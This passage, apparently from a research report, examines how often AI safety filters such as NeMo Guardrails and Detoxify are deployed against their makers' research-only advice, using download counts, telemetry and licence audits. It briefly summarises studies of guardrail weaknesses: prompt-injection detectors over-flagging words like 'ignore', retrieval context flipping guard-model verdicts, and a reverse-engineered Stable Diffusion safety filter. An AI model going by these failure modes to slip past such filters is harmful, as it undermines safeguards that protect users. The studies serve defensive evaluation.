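The most obvious reason teams deploy the tool is that NVIDIA gave mixed signals, sometimes within a single file. The README for version 0.12.0 starts with the advice against production use. Further down, NVIDIA suggests adding guardrails to a company's own language model "for safer customer interaction". In a note on the built-in guardrails, NVIDIA then says that production use requires "further development and testing", which implies that it is fine once that work is done. The first beta came with a packaged image "for easy deployment". In the tutorial, NVIDIA recommended both the library and the microservice for "production-grade" applications that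 look up documents before answering.

The company gave opposite advice in its announcements and its README. If a manager read the announcements and an engineer read the README, the manager would usually be the one to decide whether to launch.

The warning had also been up for so long that readers could learn little from it. NVIDIA used nearly the same words for the alpha version in 2023 and for version 0.17.0 in October 2025. Between those releases, it added features mainly useful in a live service, such as running several checks in parallel and recording each request for monitoring. An engineer reading the warning in 2025 could not tell whether NVIDIA had reassessed the software or had just left the text unchanged.

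Another part of the README suggests the second. In October 2025 it still included a forecast that Colang 2.0, a new version of the library's scripting language, would leave beta in version 0.12.0, though 0.12.0 had been out since at least March. An engineer who noticed this could reasonably conclude that nobody was maintaining the text, and discount the warning too.

A shortage of finished alternatives probably mattered more at the start than it does now. In 2023 Robust Intelligence wrote that products for guarding generative AI were only emerging and had a lot of room to mature. Vigil's author called the scanner an alpha, and Rebuff's makers called their tool a prototype. NVIDIA knew of no toolkit besides its own that let developers script the course of a conversation. A team that wanted this feature and heeded every notice would have had to build it or do without.

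Teams that only needed to screen messages had other options. NVIDIA's README listed hosted moderation services from OpenAI and ActiveFence, and by early 2026 the library also connected to security products from Cisco, CrowdStrike and Trend Micro. A team that deploys an experimental filter today is more likely to be avoiding cost or dependence on a supplier than to lack alternatives.

Finally, teams are under pressure to have some safeguard, partly because of the disclaimers on the models they use. A team that follows the makers' advice for MPT-30B or Stable Diffusion needs a filter, even if the filter's maker advises against deploying it.

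Customers add to the pressure to deploy. Nils Schanz of Cerence AI said that NeMo Guardrails helped the company filter harmful requests and deliver trusted assistants to carmakers. Anthony Goonetilleke of Amdocs called such technologies "essential". Both were speaking in NVIDIA's marketing material, so their praise is weak evidence of how well the filter works and better evidence that companies want to be able to tell their clients they have one.

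### Is an imperfect filter better than none?

The case for deploying an unready filter is that it can be better than none. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 harmful answers in every million conversations, and a mediocre filter stops 70 of them. Users then see 30. If the company would launch the chatbot with or without the filter, a warning that persuaded it to drop the filter would make users less safe.

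A measurement from NVIDIA supports this. The company reports on its developer page that running up to five guardrails in parallel raised policy compliance by a factor of 1.4 to 1.5 and added about half a second to each response. NVIDIA was testing its own product, and a ratio doesn't show how many failures remain. For example, a rise from 60% to 90% compliance is a factor of 1.5, but one response in ten would still violate the policies. Even so, a gain of that size is worth having if the alternative is no filter.

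The argument holds only if the company would have launched without the filter. If the filter persuaded the company to launch, the right comparison is between 30 harmful answers and none, because there would otherwise have been no chatbot. A filter can also encourage a company to offer the chatbot to more people. In the example, harmful answers exceed the original 100 once the filtered chatbot has more than about 3.3 times as many conversations as the unfiltered one would have had.

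There is little direct evidence on how common this false confidence is. Nair said that with NeMo Guardrails, Lowe's could "ensure AI-generated responses are safe, secure and reliable". No filter can ensure that, and NVIDIA claimed much less in its README. But one sentence in a press announcement isn't enough to tell what the engineers believed, or whether Lowe's would have launched without the tool.

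Companies can more easily overestimate a filter when only its makers know what it covers. The makers of the Stable Diffusion safety checker published its 17 concepts only as lists of numbers. *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter* (Rando et al., 2022) reverse-engineered the checker and found that it targeted sexual content and ignored violence and gore. A company that ran it on a children's site might have assumed that "safety" included both.

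A filter also does harm when it blocks legitimate messages, which is easy to underestimate when most messages are harmless. If 100 of 10,000 messages are harmful, a filter that catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly blocks 5% of the rest will block 90 harmful messages and 495 harmless ones. About 85% of the blocked messages are harmless, even though both error rates seem acceptable.

### What researchers have measured

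Prompt-injection detectors often make this kind of mistake when a harmless message contains suspicious words. For *InjecGuard* (2024), Hao Li and colleagues wrote 339 harmless prompts containing words common in attacks, such as "ignore", and ran existing detectors on them. Accuracy fell to around 60%, which Li and colleagues describe as close to random guessing. They chose the prompts to be difficult, so the result doesn't mean that a live service would block 40% of its users. It does suggest that some detectors react more to particular words than to the user's intent, and they may block an office worker who asks a chatbot to ignore the second column of a spreadsheet.

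Guard models can also change their verdicts when an application adds material unrelated to safety. One source of such material is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which looks up documents and gives them to a language model along with the user's question. *RAG Makes Guardrails Unsafe?* (Yining She et al., 2025) tested three versions of Llama Guard and two of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models on the same content with and without harmless documents in the context. The verdict changed in about 11% of cases when the models were checking users' inputs and in about 8% when they were checking answers. Two remedies the paper tested helped only a little.

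A changed verdict may correct an earlier mistake, but such changes mean that a team whose product retrieves documents can't rely on accuracy figures from tests run without them. NVIDIA suggests document lookup as one of the main uses for NeMo Guardrails, and NVIDIA's tutorial shows how to connect Llama Guard to this type of application.

Toxicity classifiers have a longer record of errors that affect particular groups. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019), Maarten Sap and colleagues examined tweet datasets used to train these classifiers. Classifiers trained on them were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. The bias came partly from the people who labelled the tweets. Labellers became less likely to call a tweet offensive when Sap and colleagues drew their attention to its dialect.

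Identity terms can cause the same problem. *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Lucas Dixon and colleagues, 2018) studied a classifier trained on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. The word "gay" appeared in about 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments, so the classifier learned to treat the word as a sign of toxicity. Adding harmless text containing such words to the training data reduced the bias without making the classifier much worse overall.

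Both studies are old, and current guard models work differently from the classifiers they tested, but Detoxify's makers still warn about a related problem with swear words. For people in the affected group, a biased filter may well be worse than none. If a forum automatically deletes posts in their dialect at twice the usual rate, they are less able to take part, while other users get most of the filter's benefit.

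Tools without a research-only disclaimer make these errors too. Meta released Llama Guard for use in real applications, and its verdicts also changed. NVIDIA's warning was about instability and unexpected behaviour in software under development. A team could fix all of those faults and still have a filter that misclassifies messages in some dialects. A disclaimer is therefore a poor guide to which deployments will do harm. A team learns more by testing the filter on its own users' messages, with the documents and languages its product handles.

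The harm also depends on what the product does with the tool's output. When Detoxify moves a comment to the top of a moderator's queue, as its makers intended, a mistake wastes a few seconds of the moderator's time. If a chatbot automatically blocks the message and offers no appeal, the harm from the same mistake falls entirely on the user, and the company may never find out about it.

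## How often are disclaimed safety components deployed?

As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published a direct count of how often developers deploy safety components against their makers' advice. The closest evidence is monthly download counts, which range from tens of thousands to tens of millions, and statements from a few companies. These show that some teams deploy the components, but not how many, and any estimate depends mostly on untested assumptions.

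### The available figures

The table below includes two components that aren't safety tools. OpenAI made CLIP to study image classification, and other developers later built filters from it. LangChain, whose main library helps programmers build applications on language models, published its experimental code as a separate package, langchain-experimental. LangChain (2025) describes it as "intended for research and experimental uses" and tells developers to be wary of putting it into production unless they have taken precautions and consulted their security team.

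Model download counts come from Hugging Face. Those for NeMo Guardrails and langchain-experimental come from pepy.tech and ecosyste.ms' *langchain-ai/langchain-experimental*, which both report PyPI downloads. A dash means there is no known figure or case.

| Component | Maker's advice | Licence | Downloads | Known dependents | Confirmed deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | all deployed use is out of scope | MIT (code) | 6,420,782 (month to late August 2026) | Stable Diffusion and its safety checker | public services that run Stable Diffusion |
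| CLIP ViT-B/32 | all deployed use is out of scope | MIT (code) | 23,734,261 (month to late July 2026) | – | – |
| unbiased-toxic-roberta, a Detoxify model | for research, fine-tuning or helping human moderators | Apache 2.0 | 74,822 (month to late July 2026) | – | – |
| Stable Diffusion safety checker | mainly for AI researchers | none stated | – | the Stable Diffusion pipeline in Diffusers | Replicate's paid service |
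| NeMo Guardrails | not for production, until NVIDIA dropped the warning between October 2025 and May 2026 | Apache 2.0 | 479,164 (30 days to late November 2026) | DataRobot's moderation package (optional) | Lowe's and Cerence AI, possibly through the supported version |
| langchain-experimental | for research and experiments, with caution in production | MIT | 2,525,202 (month to mid-June 2026) | 51 packages and 208 repositories | – |

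Only CLIP's notice rules out all deployment. OpenAI uses the same wording for both versions, and the smaller one, ViT-B/32, has the most downloads in the table. Hanu and the Unitary team allow Detoxify to be used to help human moderators, so a forum that uses it this way follows their advice but still adds to the download count.

The count for NeMo Guardrails dates from after NVIDIA removed its warning, so downloads of older versions are more relevant. For the last quarter, pepy.tech lists about 27,500 downloads of version 0.11.0 and about 21,300 of version 0.14.1, together roughly 3% of the total. Both are older than version 0.17.0, which still had the warning.

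Few people would choose such an old version for a new project. These downloads more likely come from existing programs whose developers "pinned" the version, meaning they set the package manager to install exactly that one. LangChain's main library shows the same pattern on a larger scale. pepy.tech's *langchain* page lists about 9.9 million downloads of version 0.1.11 in a quarter, although the library had reached version 1.4.8. Pinned downloads suggest that something still installs the old version regularly, but it could be a live service or a forgotten test.

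### What a download count includes

PyPI doesn't display download counts on its project pages, partly because they are "highly inaccurate", according to the Python Packaging User Guide's *Analyzing PyPI package downloads*. The standard installer, pip, keeps a copy of each package it downloads, so a second installation on the same machine may not add to the count. Scripts can inflate the count, and some are written to do so.

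Other organisations run copies of the registry, called mirrors, which can raise or lower the download count. CERN, the physics laboratory, has its own package index that lists langchain-experimental. If an organisation's mirror downloads a package once and passes it to fifty teams, PyPI records one download. But a mirror may also copy packages that nobody in the organisation installs. According to PyPI Stats, mirrors therefore probably hide some use of popular packages and exaggerate the use of rare ones, by an amount that is "difficult to quantify". Active mirrors also fetch every new release, so frequent releases increase a package's downloads even if it gains no users.

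Automated testing probably distorts the figures more. Many teams use continuous integration (CI), which builds and tests a program each time a programmer changes it. CI often starts with an empty machine and downloads every package again, so a team that makes 40 changes each working day could add nearly 900 downloads a month before its product has any users.

PyPI's public log can be used to remove some of this traffic. According to its PyPI page, the tool pypi-winnow-downloads leaves out downloads that the log marks as CI, along with known mirrors, web browsers and probable scanners, and keeps those made with the installers that programmers normally use. The result is closer to a count of people installing the package by hand, but not necessarily to a count of deployments. Companies often build their live services on the same automated systems that run their tests, so removing CI traffic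 also removes some of the downloads that lead to real products.

Hugging Face counts downloads differently. Because a model consists of several files, the site counts requests for one representative file, usually `config.json`, as *Models Download Stats* explains. The count includes HEAD requests, which ask for information about a file without fetching it, so checking whether a saved copy of a model is up to date can register as a download. Hugging Face doesn't remove repeat downloads by the same user, so a service that starts a hundred new servers a day may add a hundred downloads a day.

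Download counts miss some real use. According to an answer in the forum thread *Why is the monthly download count for my uploaded models still showing*, the counter may stay at zero when code fetches only the weights and not the representative file. When a developer downloads Stable Diffusion, the download also counts only toward Stable Diffusion, not toward the safety checker or CLIP text encoder bundled with it. CLIP's 6.4 million downloads therefore leave out much of its best-documented deployed use.

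Publishers can get better data on downloads than the public can. Hugging Face gives organisations that pay for its Enterprise Plus plan anonymised logs of individual requests for their models, with counts of unique downloaders. A publisher could use these logs to roughly estimate whether a million downloads came from a thousand users or a hundred thousand.

Sites that republish download figures can introduce errors. DepScope's *langchain-experimental* lists 566,406 weekly downloads for version 0.4.1, but another DepScope record for the same version lists 0. The zero is almost certainly missing data, because a later DepScope record lists 575,190, which is close to the weekly average from ecosyste.ms. DepScope awards points for popularity, so the zero lowered the package's health score from 65 to 51 out of 100.

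### Dependents, code searches and company statements

Counting dependents avoids the problem of repeated installations, because each project counts once however often it downloads the package. The developer must also have listed the package as a requirement, which takes some commitment.

The number of dependent repositories found depends heavily on which projects an index has scanned. ecosyste.ms lists 208 repositories that depend on langchain-experimental, while the French government's index, code.gouv.fr's *Package Usage*, lists 3. Its record for the same package spelled langchain_experimental lists no repositories, though both records list 51 dependent packages. One of the three repositories is a question-answering project on taxation in a folder called "exploration", which sounds more like a trial than a public service.

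Public indexes also miss private code. Langchain-experimental has about 12,000 monthly downloads for each of the 208 known repositories. Automated builds may explain some of that, but much of the traffic probably comes from projects missing from the index. For NeMo Guardrails, the index can instead overstate use, because a customer can install DataRobot's moderation package without the optional guardrails.

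Researchers can find out what a project does with a component by searching public repositories for commands that load it, then using static analysis (examining code without running it) to trace where the output goes. For example, they could tell whether a forum using Detoxify sends high-scoring comments to a moderator, in keeping with the scope statement, or deletes them automatically.

Code searches can't show whether anyone uses a program. Yasmin and colleagues found that many repositories that load models are only tutorials or toolkits, and even a working application may never have gone online. A researcher can look for signs of deployment, such as a public web address, server settings or a record of outages, but these are private for many real services. Code searches also miss projects that load a model by a name stored in a settings file.

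Download logs can't show whether a tool was deployed, but company statements sometimes do. Lowe's, for example, said that it had deployed NeMo Guardrails. But companies rarely have a reason to announce a filter, and those that do may not say which version they use. NVIDIA also chose which customers to quote, and a company that tried the library, read the warning and gave up would be unlikely to appear in a press release.

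### From downloads to deployments: an illustration

Download figures are weak evidence of how many deployments exist. For example, NeMo Guardrails was downloaded 479,164 times in 30 days, or about 111,800 times a week. To estimate deployments from that figure, one would have to remove downloads by mirrors, scanners and automated tests, divide the rest by the number of times each project downloads the package, and multiply by the share of those projects that serve real users.

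The percentages and rates below are invented for illustration. None of them is a measurement.

| Assumption | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Share of downloads from mirrors, scanners and scripts | 40% | 10% |
| Share of the remainder from automated tests | 95% | 50% |
| Remaining downloads per project per week | 20 | 2 |
| Share of projects that are deployed | 5% | 40% |
| Estimated deployments | about 8 | about 10,000 |

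In the low case, about 67,100 downloads remain after removing mirrors and similar traffic, and about 3,350 remain after also removing tests. At 20 downloads per project, that is 168 projects, of which 5% are deployed. In the high case, about 100,600 downloads remain after the first step and 50,300 after the second. At about two downloads per project, that is about 25,200 projects, of which 40% are deployed.

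The high estimate is 1,200 times the low one, although no single assumption differs by more than a factor of ten. The low estimate of eight is probably too low, since NVIDIA named three companies in a single announcement, though some or all of them may have used the supported version. The true number could also exceed the high estimate of ten thousand, because one download by a company's internal mirror could supply many products.

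If PyPI's log gave the exact shares of downloads that came from mirrors and automated tests, the range would narrow, but the high estimate would still be 80 times the low one. This is because the log doesn't show how many projects account for the remaining downloads or what those projects do.

Download counts are also an unreliable way to compare deployments between components. Under the same assumptions, langchain-experimental would have between about 44 and 53,000 deployments. It has more than five times as many downloads as NeMo Guardrails, but could easily have fewer deployments because the two ranges overlap so much.

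### What NeMo Guardrails reports to NVIDIA

Developers can have their software report when it runs, so they don't have to guess how much it is used from downloads. NVIDIA added this reporting, called telemetry, in version 0.22.0, which GitPedia dates to 22 May 2026. NVIDIA wants to learn which features and "deployment patterns" are most common.

NVIDIA's *Telemetry* describes how it works. When a program starts the guardrails, the library sends NVIDIA a startup message. It then sends another message, called a heartbeat, every ten minutes until the program stops. Each message contains:

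- the versions of NeMo Guardrails and Python, and the operating system
- the companies or services that supply the language models, but not the models' names
- the number and types of guardrails, and which built-in features are on
- whether a developer's own code, a server or the interactive chat command started the library
- the time, and a random session number.

The messages don't include prompts, answers, usernames, IP addresses or the number of requests. A session lasts as long as one running process, and the library creates a new session number after every restart.

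NVIDIA tries to exclude tests from its figures. The library sends nothing if it detects a CI system or pytest, a common testing tool. NVIDIA states in the code's documentation, *nemoguardrails.telemetry*, that the figures should "reflect real deployments only". This makes them a better starting point than PyPI's count, which includes automated tests.

The reports still don't reliably distinguish production from testing, because they have no field for it. The `deploymentType` field records only how the library started. If a company runs its public chatbot on a guardrails server and keeps an identical private copy for testing, both would send the same kind of report. The reports also don't show whether anybody sent the chatbot a message.

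NVIDIA could make an informed guess about which sessions are live services from the pattern of messages. A server that runs for 30 days without a restart sends 4,320 heartbeats, while a program left open for an eight-hour working day sends 48. Sessions that start from the chat command are probably trials, and so are most sessions on a Mac, since companies seldom run public services on Macs. A long session on Linux with several guardrails switched on is more likely to be a live service, though it could also be a forgotten test server.

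Counting deployments would be harder because one deployment can create many sessions. Web servers often divide their work among several processes, and NVIDIA's code gives each forked process a new session number. A chatbot with eight such processes that restarts nightly would produce 240 sessions in 30 days. The reports contain nothing that identifies the company, so NVIDIA couldn't use them to tell this chatbot from 240 small projects that each ran once.

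Some deployments would never appear in these reports. Users can switch reporting off with a setting or by creating a file, and a bank that blocks unapproved outgoing traffic would also block the reports. The library tries to send each message only once and waits up to five seconds. Versions before 0.22.0 don't report at all, and they made up at least a fifth of the quarter's downloads on pepy.tech.

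A bigger problem for anyone studying disclaimers is that no version of the library both has the warning against production use and sends reports. The May 2026 README in which NVIDIA describes the reporting no longer has the warning. Even NVIDIA's complete records therefore couldn't show how many teams deployed the library against its advice, though they could help measure deployment from now on. NVIDIA says in the README that it will share adoption trends, but it doesn't seem to have published any yet. Those figures would be much more useful if the library had a voluntary setting for developers to declare that a system was in production.

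### Why well-known cases can't give a rate

CLIP, the safety checker and NeMo Guardrails all reached products, but these cases are well known largely because people used the components, so they don't show that disclaimers rarely work. If a notice had stopped everyone from deploying a toxicity classifier, there would be no press release or forum thread to find, and probably few downloads.

There are also at least two ways to define the deployment rate. It could be the share of disclaimed tools that ever reach a product, or the share of teams that considered a disclaimed tool and went on to deploy it. The second is more relevant to whether disclaimers stop deployment, but teams don't normally record the tools they reject.

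A disclaimer can be effective even if the tool is still deployed many times. Suppose 10,000 teams would deploy a popular tool if it had no disclaimer, and the disclaimer deters 95% of them. That leaves 500 deployments. If 20 teams would deploy an obscure tool and its disclaimer deters only half of them, that leaves 10. Judged by deployment counts alone, the second disclaimer would look more effective, although it deterred a much smaller share of teams.

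The error is hard to correct because most commercial products don't publish their source code. Companies that do publish it may also treat notices differently from those that don't, for example because outsiders can check what they use. It isn't obvious whether that would make public projects look more or less careful than private ones.

### A study that could measure the effect

A convincing study would start with a list of tools chosen without regard to whether anyone had deployed them. The map of content-safety filters by François and colleagues is a possible starting point, and registry searches could add less prominent tools. The list should include failed and abandoned projects, or it would repeat the selection problem.

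Researchers would then draw a random sample of disclaimed tools at several levels of popularity, so that a few large projects don't dominate the results. LlamaFirewall, a set of security scanners for AI applications, had 6,256 downloads in one month of spring 2026, according to PyPI Stats' *llamafirewall* page. That is less than a seventieth of NeMo Guardrails' count for November. Two people should classify each notice independently and save a dated copy, since makers change their notices.

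The study would need to compare each disclaimed tool with a similar tool that has no disclaimer. Tools could be matched on function, release date, licence, the size of the organisation behind them and accuracy on the same tests. Current downloads are a poor choice for matching because, if disclaimers reduce downloads, pairing tools with equal downloads would hide part of that effect.

For each tool, the researchers would search code and dependency records for downstream projects, including those that get the tool through another package. They would classify a random sample as tests, demonstrations, research or deployments. The people classifying the projects should not know which tools had disclaimers, where possible. For deployments of disclaimed tools, the researchers would also check whether the team had met the maker's conditions, such as human review.

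The study would need to be fairly large, but not impossibly so. Suppose 30% of the downstream uses of tools without disclaimers are deployments, and researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a drop to 20% for tools with disclaimers, at the usual 5% significance level. They would need about 290 uses in each group if all the uses were independent. But uses of the same tool tend to be similar. With ten uses per tool and a modest correlation of 0.1 between uses of the same tool, they would need about 560 uses, or 56 tools, in each group.

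Private code would need a separate approach. Some companies keep inventories of the software in their products and might share them in confidence. Toolmakers could also share Hugging Face's logs of unique downloaders, or let researchers survey their users. A survey should ask about the tools teams rejected as well as those they chose, because none of the other sources here could supply the missing denominator.

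Even among carefully matched tools, a lower deployment rate could reflect the quality of the tool rather than the warning, because makers probably attach warnings to their weaker tools. Comparing the same tool before and after its warning changed would help, but only if little else changed. NeMo Guardrails had about 65,000 weekly downloads in spring 2026, according to DepScope, and about 112,000 in November. NVIDIA had removed its warning by May, but it also released several new versions in that period and made LangChain an optional dependency, so the growth can't be attributed to the warning's removal.

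An experiment would distinguish between the two explanations. A registry could show a tool's research-only disclaimer beside the download command to a random half of the developers who visit the tool's page, then ask all of them six months later whether they were using the tool in a live product.

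## Do restrictive licences change what developers do?

Many developers seem to pay little attention to restrictive licences. A research-only rule in a licence should still influence them more than a README warning, because it binds them in a way the warning doesn't. Most of the evidence comes from comparing the licences of AI models with those of the programs that load them. These comparisons show only indirectly whether anyone deployed a tool against its terms, and they miss every developer who read the terms and chose something else.

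### Behavioural-use and research-only licences

A behavioural-use licence lets people use, modify and share a model but prohibits a list of harmful uses. Many of these licences belong to a family called Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL). Esser's *Release under CreativeML Open RAIL M License* (2022), an update to the Stable Diffusion project's files, placed the model under a RAIL licence called CreativeML Open RAIL-M. This licence allows commercial products but prohibits uses such as harassment, medical advice and fully automated decisions that adversely affect someone's legal rights. Anyone who shares the model or offers it as a service must put the same prohibitions in their own terms.

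These licences spread quickly at first. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2024), in *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption*, counted 209 models with RAIL licences on Hugging Face in September 2022 and 41,700 in January 2024, or 24% of all models with a licence. In a 2025 count that included similar licences such as Meta's, McDuff and colleagues found nearly 80,000 models, but the share had fallen to 12%.

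A behavioural-use licence doesn't keep an experimental tool out of products, because it doesn't prohibit ordinary deployment. A maker who wants to prevent such deployment needs a research-only licence. The online licence generator that McDuff and colleagues studied offers one, called ResearchRAIL, along with types for proprietary and open releases. The maker picks a type and chooses whether the licence covers a model, source code or an application. The generator then adds ten compulsory prohibitions, and the maker can select up to fifteen more.

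McDuff and colleagues don't give an exact share for ResearchRAIL, but it was the most popular of the three types, so it must account for at least 103 of the 308 licences. Nearly half of the 308 covered source code.

The demand for research-only licences doesn't show whether anybody obeys them. People who seek out a generator for restrictive licences are not typical, and some may never have released anything under the licence they made. Licence makers would also struggle to find out whether users comply. McDuff and colleagues describe tools for tracking adherence as "severely lacking", since a code scanner may detect that a program uses a restricted component but not what the program is for.

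### How often do projects keep a model's terms?

Licence drift is the loss or loosening of licence terms as people reuse a dataset or model in other models and applications. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) carried out the largest audit of it in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*. They collected data on 1.6 million models and 365,000 datasets from Hugging Face up to April 2025, then looked for the models in public code.

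For this step they took the 9,112 models with more than 20 "likes" and searched Python files on GitHub for each model's full name. They converted each file into a syntax tree, which represents the structure of the code, and compared it with about 11,000 patterns for running a model, so a model named only in a comment didn't count. This left 136,375 repositories using 6,999 models. They then used a program called ScanCode to identify the licences in each repository.

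Jewitt and colleagues treat a licence as a set of permissions, duties and prohibitions. Two licences conflict if one requires something that the other prohibits. For example, a model's licence might require developers to share their source code when they distribute a program, while the program's own licence forbids sharing it. The team used an existing compatibility table for ordinary software licences and the official rules for Creative Commons licences. They worked out the rules for machine-learning licences, such as RAIL and Meta's Llama licences, by reading the licence texts. They concluded that these licences commonly require an application to include their original terms, even if the application's own code has a different licence.

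By these rules, 128,568 of 362,424 links between a model and a repository (35.5%) were in conflict. The team also measured how often a repository had the same category of licence as the model it used. The table compares these retention rates with each category's share of all repository licences, which is a rough estimate of how often the two would match by chance.

| Category of the model's licence | Repositories with the same category | Category's share of all repository licences |
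|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Non-commercial | 6.7% | 0.9% |
| Copyleft | 25.3% | 6.3% |
| Permissive | 91.9% | 90.6% |

A copyleft licence requires anyone who distributes a modified version to use the same or compatible terms. Developers keep copyleft licences more often than they keep machine-learning licences, possibly because copyleft has a much longer history in software.

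Jewitt and colleagues have no research-only category, so non-commercial licences are the closest substitute. These licences account for a small part of the conflicts. In four of the ten most common conflict patterns, a non-commercial model ends up in a repository with a permissive or public-domain licence. These four patterns cover 12,646 links, or 9.8% of all conflicts and 3.5% of all links. Machine-learning licences, most of which allow commercial deployment, account for 86% of conflicts.

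Non-commercial licences are an inexact substitute for research-only licences. A charity can deploy a model for real users under a non-commercial licence, but not under a research-only one. Conversely, some research-only licences would allow a company's laboratory to run experiments that a strict non-commercial licence might not.

### What a conflict does and doesn't show

The 35.5% figure depends heavily on the rules for machine-learning licences. When Jewitt and colleagues checked the same links, the conflict rate was 3.2% with the European Union's compatibility table and 1.1% with a table from an earlier study of models in open-source software. The older tables mostly omit terms specific to AI, so they probably miss real breaches. But removing every conflict involving a machine-learning licence from the team's own results lowers the rate to 4.9%, close to the European figure.

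Many of the machine-learning conflicts may not be breaches, because developers normally choose a licence for their own code. If a program under the MIT licence downloads Stable Diffusion when it starts, the MIT licence covers the program, and Stable Diffusion's terms still apply to the model. CreativeML Open RAIL-M requires developers to pass its prohibitions on to their users, but a company that runs a public service could do this in its terms of service, which ScanCode wouldn't detect on GitHub.

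In the same study, 81.5% of repositories that call a proprietary AI service over the internet also had permissive licences. Their developers were almost certainly licensing the code they had written, not OpenAI's or Google's models, and developers who load open models probably mean to do the same.

Developers who break licence terms can often fix the conflict by choosing a different licence for their repository. Jewitt and colleagues found that this would resolve 86.4% of the conflicts in their study. They class non-commercial terms as harder to fix, because changing an application's licence cannot remove a restriction on the model inside it.

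Those non-commercial conflicts are also the most likely to mislead someone. Suppose a student publishes a moderation bot under the MIT licence, and the bot loads a toxicity classifier that is free only for non-commercial use. The student has sold nothing and may not have broken any rule. A company that sees the MIT label, copies the bot and sells it would unknowingly breach the classifier's licence.

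A public repository isn't a deployment, either. In a second audit, *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026), some of the same researchers excluded projects with no stars, GitHub's version of likes, because they regarded them as toys. This cut their sample of repositories that load a model from 167,959 to 66,819. If the 2025 sample is similar, well over half of its repositories have no stars.

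Neither audit can count the developers whom a licence deterred, but the 2025 data allow a crude check. If non-commercial terms deterred many developers, models with those terms should be rarer in GitHub projects than on Hugging Face. They make up 3.6% of the models whose licences the team could classify, and they appear in at least 3.5% of the links between models and GitHub projects. The second figure is a minimum because it counts only links with licence conflicts. These figures show no sign of deterrence, but the team traced only popular models, and most people who publish code on GitHub aren't selling it, so a ban on commercial use wouldn't affect them.

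The retention rates are weak evidence that restrictive licences do influence developers. Repositories that use a non-commercial model have a non-commercial licence themselves about seven times as often as expected by chance. Some developers may have read the model's licence and copied its terms. A more mundane explanation is that university groups often publish a model and its code together under the same licence.

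### Terms that disappear between models

A guard model can lose its restrictions before any application developer sees it, because people often retrain or compress a model and publish the result under a new name. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) examined 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and compared the licences of derived models with those of the models they were based on. The licence differed in 15% of about 320,000 such pairs. The changes were usually from restrictive or company-specific terms to permissive or copyleft ones. Google's Gemma licence, for instance, most often changed to Apache or MIT, although Google requires anyone who passes on a derived model to include its agreement.

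Laufer and colleagues suggest that developers feel more pressure to be open than fear of enforcement. That is plausible, but the licence stayed the same in 85% of the pairs of original and adapted models.

Results for non-commercial terms were more mixed in an earlier count. In *An Empirical Analysis of Machine Learning Model and Dataset Documentation, Supply Chain*, Stalnaker, Wintersgill and colleagues (2024) found that licences differed in 24% of 274,104 pairs of models, partly because they included pairs in which only one model had a licence. The most common change was from a non-commercial Creative Commons licence to Apache, with 11,001 cases, followed by the reverse, with 7,427. Including changes between commercial and non-commercial Creative Commons licences, the restriction disappeared in about 12,400 cases and was added in about 10,100.

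Adding a restriction is usually lawful and dropping one usually isn't, so the two figures don't offset each other. They still show that developers don't only move away from restrictive licences, since thousands of people took models that anyone could sell and released their own versions for non-commercial use only.

Some developers also take care over the licence terms they inherit. Stalnaker and colleagues describe an uploader who compressed a model whose licence was labelled "other" and noticed that it derived from Meta's Llama 2. The uploader restored Meta's licence, kept the "other" label, and asked Hugging Face how the two applied together, but Hugging Face had no official position.

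Developers fail to follow even licence terms that take almost no effort, such as the duty to pass on a permissive licence's text and copyright notice. The 2026 audit by Jewitt and colleagues found both in only 3.2% of 4,077 models labelled MIT, Apache or BSD. The biggest publishers did no better, with both present in 7 of 462 models and datasets from 15 leading organisations.

The team then traced the few models with complete paperwork into 2,104 uses in applications. The application kept the model's copyright notice in 121 of these uses (5.75%). Many of the others may have broken no rule, since an application that downloads a model by name doesn't redistribute it. But leaving out a copyright line brings no commercial gain, so the low rate suggests that developers often don't look at a model's licence files, rather than that they read the terms and decide to break them. Developers who don't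 look at those files would also miss a research-only rule in them.

Most models on Hugging Face have no licence. RedMonk's *License Distribution on Hugging Face*, a scan of about 2.9 million models in 2026, found that almost 70% had none. The share was about 62% in both Stalnaker and colleagues' data and McDuff and colleagues' 2025 count. Many of these models are probably personal experiments that only their makers use.

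A missing licence is legally stricter than a research-only one, at least for anything copyright covers, because the owner has given nobody permission to do anything. But people don't treat it that way. For example, the Stable Diffusion safety checker has no stated licence, and Replicate still hosts a copy that customers pay to run.

### Can makers enforce a restriction?

Whether a court would uphold a research-only rule on a guard model depends first on whether anybody owns the weights. Henderson and Lemley think probably nobody does, because American copyright requires a human author with creative control over the result. Engineers choose the data and the training method, but an automated process sets the individual numbers. Weights also function as a procedure for turning inputs into outputs, and copyright doesn't protect procedures.

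One objection is that courts protect compiled programs, which are also long strings of numbers that people can't read. Henderson and Lemley reply that a compiler translates code a programmer wrote, while weights have no human-written original. Chae and colleagues (2026) agree that weights are unlikely to qualify for protection, but add that there is no settled precedent.

A maker without copyright would have to rely on a contract, and federal copyright law can override a contract claim that amounts to a copyright claim under another name. American courts disagree about how far this override, called pre-emption, goes. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), an appeals court found that a ban on commercial use of a database was different enough from copyright to survive. Henderson and Lemley expect courts that follow this case to uphold a non-commercial term on model weights against a pre-emption challenge.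 In *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), however, a district judge in California rejected X's attempt to stop a company from collecting public posts that X didn't own, partly because stopping it would have given X a private version of copyright. A non-commercial term on weights could fail for the same reason.

Henderson and Lemley think bans on harmful conduct are more likely to be enforced, because a rule against impersonating people, for example, protects the public and has little to do with copying. A research-only rule is more like a non-commercial term. It excludes harmless products as well as harmful ones, so whether it would be enforced probably depends on which court heard the case.

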